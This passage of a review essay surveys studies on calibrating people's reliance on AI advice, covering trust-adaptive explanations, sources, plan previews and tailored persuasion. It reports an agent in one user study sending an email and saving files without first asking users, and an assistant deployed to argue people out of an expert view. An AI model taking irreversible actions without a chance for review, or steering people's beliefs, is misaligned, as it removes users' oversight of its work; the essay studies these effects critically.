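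In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

These ratings predicted how much doctors relied on the AI for the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

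The experimenters therefore changed what the AI showed based on the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, the AI gave a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

| | Reduction in inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | 9–38% | 10–19% |
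| Counter-explanation at high trust | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The results of up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy come from different interventions. They also cover only problems where trust was low or high and the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

In a further test with laypeople, a ten-second wait after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help when trust was low.

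Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the explanations with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 laypeople. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% on problems where the person and the model disagreed and the person's trust was either low or high.

These results don't establish that users got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the measure of inappropriate reliance can also fall when users just become more willing to agree. The measure adds the share of right advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted. Suppose doctors with low trust accept 32% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice, for a total of 68% + 8% = 76%. If they become more willing to agree and accept 68% of right advice and 32% of wrong advice, the total falls to 32% + 32% = 64%, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*) is still about 0.94.

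The groups also may not be fully comparable, because an explanation can change how much trust a person reports later, and therefore which of her decisions count as low-trust or high-trust.

Outside an experiment, few users would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from information such as the AI's recent accuracy, but their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust and were poor at identifying when it was low or high. Fixed thresholds also don't account for whether the trust is deserved. A trust rating of 9 may be reasonable if the AI is right 95% of the time, and a counter-explanation could then do harm. Okamura and Yamada's method avoids this problem by comparing success rates, but someone has to estimate those rates.

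### Learning which opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose using a contextual bandit to learn when to follow the person and when to follow the AI. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses among options based on the features of each case and learns from the rewards it receives. Theirs takes as input the facts of the case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the decision the two are about to make together. It estimates which answer will earn the highest reward and marks any opinion that matches it as trustworthy. If none matches, it can suggest that answer instead.

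They measure miscalibration as *T* = *G* − *g*, where *G* is the reward from making the best decision every time and *g* is the reward earned. In data on colonoscopy diagnoses, doctors using an AI earned 5,979 of 8,619 possible points, so *T* was 2,640. Following the bandit's answers would have reduced *T* to about 761.

Henrique and Santos tested the method without live users, on three existing datasets covering speed dating, defendants' risk of violating release terms, and colonoscopies. They report 10% to 38% more reward, apparently compared with the AI alone, and their main tables show gains of 14% to 51% over people using the AI. Both comparisons assume that people would always adopt the bandit's answer, but real users would have to decide whether to trust it.

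The results may also be too optimistic. These gains come from whichever of three algorithms did best on each dataset, and the one that did best on the defendant data did worse than people on the speed-dating data. The colonoscopy data contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, so the bandit may have benefited from seeing the same lesion's outcome many times. The bandit also needs the outcome of each decision immediately, which would be impossible for parole.

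### When information is worth the effort

Contextual information is worth reading if the expected loss from the errors it prevents exceeds the cost of reading it:

*e* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the information prevents a mistake, minus the share in which it causes one. *L* is the loss from a mistake, and *c* is the cost of reading the information, including mental effort. In the Mars landing task, mental effort rose when participants saw the conditions.

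Suppose an agent processes 1,000 files, 200 of which are missing documents. Reading background information costs £5 of staff time per file. Reading it for the 200 incomplete files prevents 16 mistakes, and reading it for the other 800 as well prevents four more.

| Loss from one mistake | Net benefit, all files | Net benefit, incomplete files only |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | −£4,600 | −£680 |
| £500 | £5,000 | £7,000 |
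| £50,000 | £995,000 | £799,000 |

If a mistake costs £20, staff should not read the information. At £500, they should read it only for the incomplete files, and at £50,000 they should read it every time. Showing information selectively is therefore most useful at moderate stakes, if the system can identify the cases where errors are likely.

The same condition applies to answering first. In the alien task, answering first added 14 seconds under time pressure and raised scores by two points. If that difference is real, answering first is worthwhile only if a complete mistake adds more than 14 / 0.02 = 700 seconds of work, or about 12 minutes. Reading only part of the information can also fail to justify the effort, since participants in the income-prediction task delegated clearly better only when they had both sets of charts.

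Users will tend to compare the effort with what they personally stand to gain. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A parole examiner spends her own time on checking, but the prisoner or the public bears most of the loss from a mistake. She may therefore skip information that is worth reading, and requiring users to engage with it is easiest to justify in cases like hers.

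## Context for the answers and actions of language-model assistants

For every prisoner, the parole agent recommends either approval or refusal. The examiner might also use an assistant built on a language model, an AI system that generates text, to summarise a prisoner's file, explain a point of law or email the prison for a missing report. She needs contextual information for these answers and actions too, but they are harder to judge than a recommendation with two options.

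### How these assistants differ from a fixed adviser

In a two-option task, a user who rejects wrong advice is left with the right answer, but if the examiner rejects a wrong summary of a file, she still has to find out what the file says. The summary may also be wrong in only one sentence out of ten, so she has to find the error, not just decide whether to accept the whole summary.

The wording of an answer seldom helps a user find an error in it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these models' answers are often fluent and convincing even when they are wrong. A model can also answer the same question differently at different times, so the answer a user checked last week may not be the one she gets today. The model's stated confidence may not reveal an error either, especially if the assistant gains from being trusted.

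A developer can chart an income model's accuracy by education and occupation, but can't list in advance everything people will ask a general assistant. In the quiz competition run by Gor and colleagues, the 16 agents had different strengths, and their accuracy on the same questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Human teams silenced them more often on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. Such topics give only a rough idea of where an agent fails.

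Assistants that act, usually called agents in this literature, can also make mistakes at many points in a task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a five-step task without error 77% of the time but a 20-step task only 36% of the time. A user who has seen it do well on short tasks could expect far too much of it on long ones. Some steps also can't be reversed. If the agent has already emailed the wrong prison, the examiner gains little by rejecting its work.

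### Background passages

Many question-answering systems show a passage that supports the answer, but the passage may lack a fact that the user needs to check the answer. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system finds an article about the film and answers "Alicia Vikander". The article doesn't mention that Vikander is Swedish, so a user who doesn't know this can't spot the mistake.

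Goyal and colleagues tested whether a background passage containing the missing fact would help people judge a language model's answers. Their analysis covered 95 online participants, who each judged seven right answers and three wrong ones from a version of BERT, a model that is tiny by current standards. Everyone saw the main passage, and some also saw the background passage.

| | Main passage only | With background passage |
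|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 89% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 47% |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence in wrong judgements, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.89 |

Participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, accepting fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. Their acceptance rates correspond to a rise in *d′*, a measure of this ability, from about 0.95 to 1.25. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly (p = .14), but only three in ten answers were wrong, so rejecting more of them could not have raised it much.

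People with the background passage still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, which is surprising because the two passages together contained everything they needed to reject them. Goyal and colleagues found that highlighting the relevant sentences for another group did not reduce over-reliance any further, so difficulty in finding them was probably not the main reason. Some participants may have seen no need to check. One noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in the question, but chose "certain" anyway because the AI was usually right.

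Background passages also seemed to make people more confident when they were wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in over-reliance. Its p-value was .03, above the threshold of .01 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests, while the result for over-reliance was borderline (p = .01). The experimenters also knew which fact was missing from each main passage, whereas a real system would have to identify the missing fact and find a passage that supplied it.

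### Explanations and sources

Current assistants often give supporting details with an answer, and sometimes links to sources. Kim and colleagues tested both with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The experimenters varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons for believing the answer, which may have had little to do with how the model produced it.

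| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources instead helped people judge the answers. It increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = .002).

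An explanation can still help if the assistant is accurate enough. If people accepted answers at the rates in the table, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only when the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. These figures are rough, because people would probably accept more answers from such an assistant once they had seen how good it was.

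Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This is a correlation, since participants chose when to click, and those who were already suspicious may have clicked more. Even those who clicked usually kept the wrong answer, although the sources were real and tended to be accurate.

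Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Several participants wrote that Theta seemed more credible when it supplied sources. This reassurance is risky with real assistants, which sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that revealed the error. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but put the country's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The experimenters did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment does not show whether people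 would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation.

### Evidence on the same screen

People may read the evidence more often if it is easier to reach. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants assessed eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents they could open in the same window. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The experimenters had also told them to consider the documents reasonably reliable and given them up to five minutes per claim, so convenience may not be the only reason they read more than Kim and colleagues' participants.

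One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They used 73% of right predictions and 36% of wrong ones, with a *d′* of about 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations therefore didn't help people judge the predictions, but they didn't clearly increase over-reliance either.

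The paper's discussion suggests that access to the evidence prevented explanations from misleading people. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Participants who rejected a prediction by choosing to do more research didn't have to do that research, which may have made them more cautious than they would be at work.

Participants who were given explanations read less of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. The experimenters assigned the explanations at random, so this is good evidence that the explanations caused the difference. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it could where an explanation misrepresents its source.

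The other findings on evidence are correlations. People who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more often (r = .26) and the evidence less often (r = −.29). They also accepted more of its predictions (r = .43). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, calls the same trust scores "subjective reliance". It adds that participants relied less on the AI and felt more confident in their decisions when they used the evidence.

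Distrust could lead people to check the evidence, or the evidence could reveal mistakes that make them distrust the AI. Participants rated their trust only after the last claim, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which fits the first explanation.

Both versions of the study also report that trust correlated negatively with use of the AI's predictions within every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This is unlikely if the overall correlation is positive, because the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they used the predictions. The three figures may be mislabeled correlations between trust and use of the evidence, since their average, −0.29, is exactly the overall correlation between those two measures.

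When an assistant's output isn't a factual claim, the user needs something else to check it against. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) found that teachers handed over part of a task when an outside standard, such as a textbook or marking criteria, defined a correct result and they could apply it themselves. Teachers who would accept AI marking insisted that the model have a rubric. The paper proposes that tools ask for the relevant standard first and show it beside each output. These findings are about when teachers delegate, not whether they catch errors. Some teachers also marked quizzes themselves despite having an answer key, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort.

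### Delegating a question and judging an answer

A user deciding whether to delegate a question has to predict how well the assistant will answer it. Once she has an answer, she can examine it, and different information becomes useful. Gor and colleagues observed the same expert quiz players making decisions at both stages.

In the delegation phase, a moderator read a question clue by clue, and any human or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, but a wrong one given before the end of the question lost five and stopped the rest of the team from answering. Teams could mute an agent before a question, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. If they left it on, its answer counted before they could check it.

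Teams started with no accuracy figures and knew the agents only by nicknames, so they had to judge the agents by their performance in the competition. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and that together the teams gained 79% of what they could have with perfectly timed muting. These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows what the human players would have answered if an agent had not interrupted first.

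Teams usually muted agents at the wrong time. They acted too late in 73% of cases, often after the agent had already lost them points, and too early in another 18%, by almost ten questions on average. One team immediately muted an agent that had answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues also report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, but this doesn't fit the other figures, because the early decisions would make the average only about 1.8 questions earlier and the late ones would make it later.

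In the adoption phase, teams first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. One researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. The most common reason was that the agents agreed (55%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35%). Teams cited explanations in 4% of cases and confidence scores in 2%. They were probably right to ignore the scores, because following them gave the right answer only 52% of the time.

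Agreement could also mislead teams. When one agent had made the same mistake as the team, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own right answer more than 10% of the time. Many of these agents used the same few underlying language models, so a team that treated their agreement as independent confirmation would be double counting.

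Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% higher rate of abandoning wrong answers. But the features that best predicted whether an agent was right, such as coherent reasoning, mostly differed from those that predicted which answers teams chose. Teams tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording close to the question. These results are correlations, and Gor and colleagues warn that agents may have given better explanations on easier questions.

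Teams seemed to learn which agent to believe. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the competition. Part of this rise may be due to topics changing between rounds and to weaker teams not reaching the later knockout rounds.

### Plans shown before an agent acts

If an agent takes several steps, a user can look at its plan before deciding whether to let it continue. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this in a simulated environment with 248 people and six everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking a flight, making a credit card payment and planning a trip.

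The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, with smaller steps grouped under larger ones. It then turned the plan into a series of actions, each using a tool such as a flight search. The experimenters varied how much people took part in each stage. Those involved in planning could change the plan before the agent acted on it, and those involved in execution could correct the agent's actions as it worked.

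Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution, which could improve the results, but it did not calibrate their trust in the outcome. In the view of He and colleagues, plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

Like an explanation, a plan can look convincing when it is wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her credit card bill, and it plans to look up the card balance, select her current account and pay the full amount. Each step looks sensible, but the payment will fail if the account doesn't hold enough money. She can't tell this from the plan and would notice the problem only if the screen also showed the account balance.

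But He and colleagues also report that user involvement demanded a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users' changes made the plan worse. Users who can edit every plan may therefore worsen good plans as well as fix bad ones.

### Actions without a preview

Users may object to an agent's action even when they think it did the work well. Pochampally, An and Chen call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026). They watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students, none of whom had used OpenClaw before, rated it on scales from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

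| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted more control over the email than over anything else (p < .003 for each comparison). All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, though the schedule was useful.

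Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They cite the assignment check, which students rated much like the low-stakes tasks even though the researchers had classed its stakes as the highest. In that task, the agent only identified the file to submit, so students could check it before acting. The researchers acknowledge that the assignment check and the email task differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of irreversibility. Students also rated the email lowest for success, and its poorer quality may explain part of the fall in trust.

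It is also hard to say that the students had not authorised the email, because the task was to draft and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students may therefore have objected less to the agent exceeding its instructions than to having no chance to see the email before it was sent.

A preview would give them that chance. It would also be easier to check than a plan, because it would show the exact email the professor will receive, not just a step labelled "send email". But the study did not test previews, and someone who wants to approve an action may not notice what is wrong with it. Frequent requests for approval would also take time, and people might learn to click without reading. Pochampally and colleagues propose a reasonable compromise in which users set permissions by type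 of action, so that an agent may search files freely but must always ask before sending an email.

### Tailoring an answer to the user

An assistant can also fit its answer to the reader. If a nurse asks about flood barriers, it might compare them to hospital triage. This may make the answer easier to understand, but it gives her no new evidence about whether the answer is right. A source, a marking rubric or a preview of an email gives a user something to check. This tailoring also differs from assistance that adapts to a user's trust, which is meant to correct how much the user relies on the assistant.

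In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested tailored answers on 407 people. Participants read that a fictional city was considering a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts, and decided again.

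The assistant drew on the same prepared arguments in every condition. For some participants, it explained them with analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies, which the paper calls contextualization. For some, it also showed warmth by greeting them, praising their questions and using emojis. The researchers measured persuasion by the change in participants' confidence in the experts, and reliance by the change in participants' decisions.

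The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Contextualization and warmth each made it less persuasive when used alone, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither had a detectable effect on reliance. In every condition, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded and relied on it more, but this is a correlation, and there was no sign that contextualization or warmth worked by raising trust.

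People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied on the assistant more, although they did not trust it more. This is a correlation, and the experiment did not test how much people actually knew about AI.

None of this shows whether the assistant made decisions worse. Yazan and colleagues designed the scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, so a change of mind counts as neither over-reliance nor appropriate reliance. The experiment also doesn't establish their suggestion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, because the assistant always spoke last and could answer questions, whereas the experts' assessment was a fixed text. Testing that would have required another group in which a human expert made the same arguments in the same kind of conversation.
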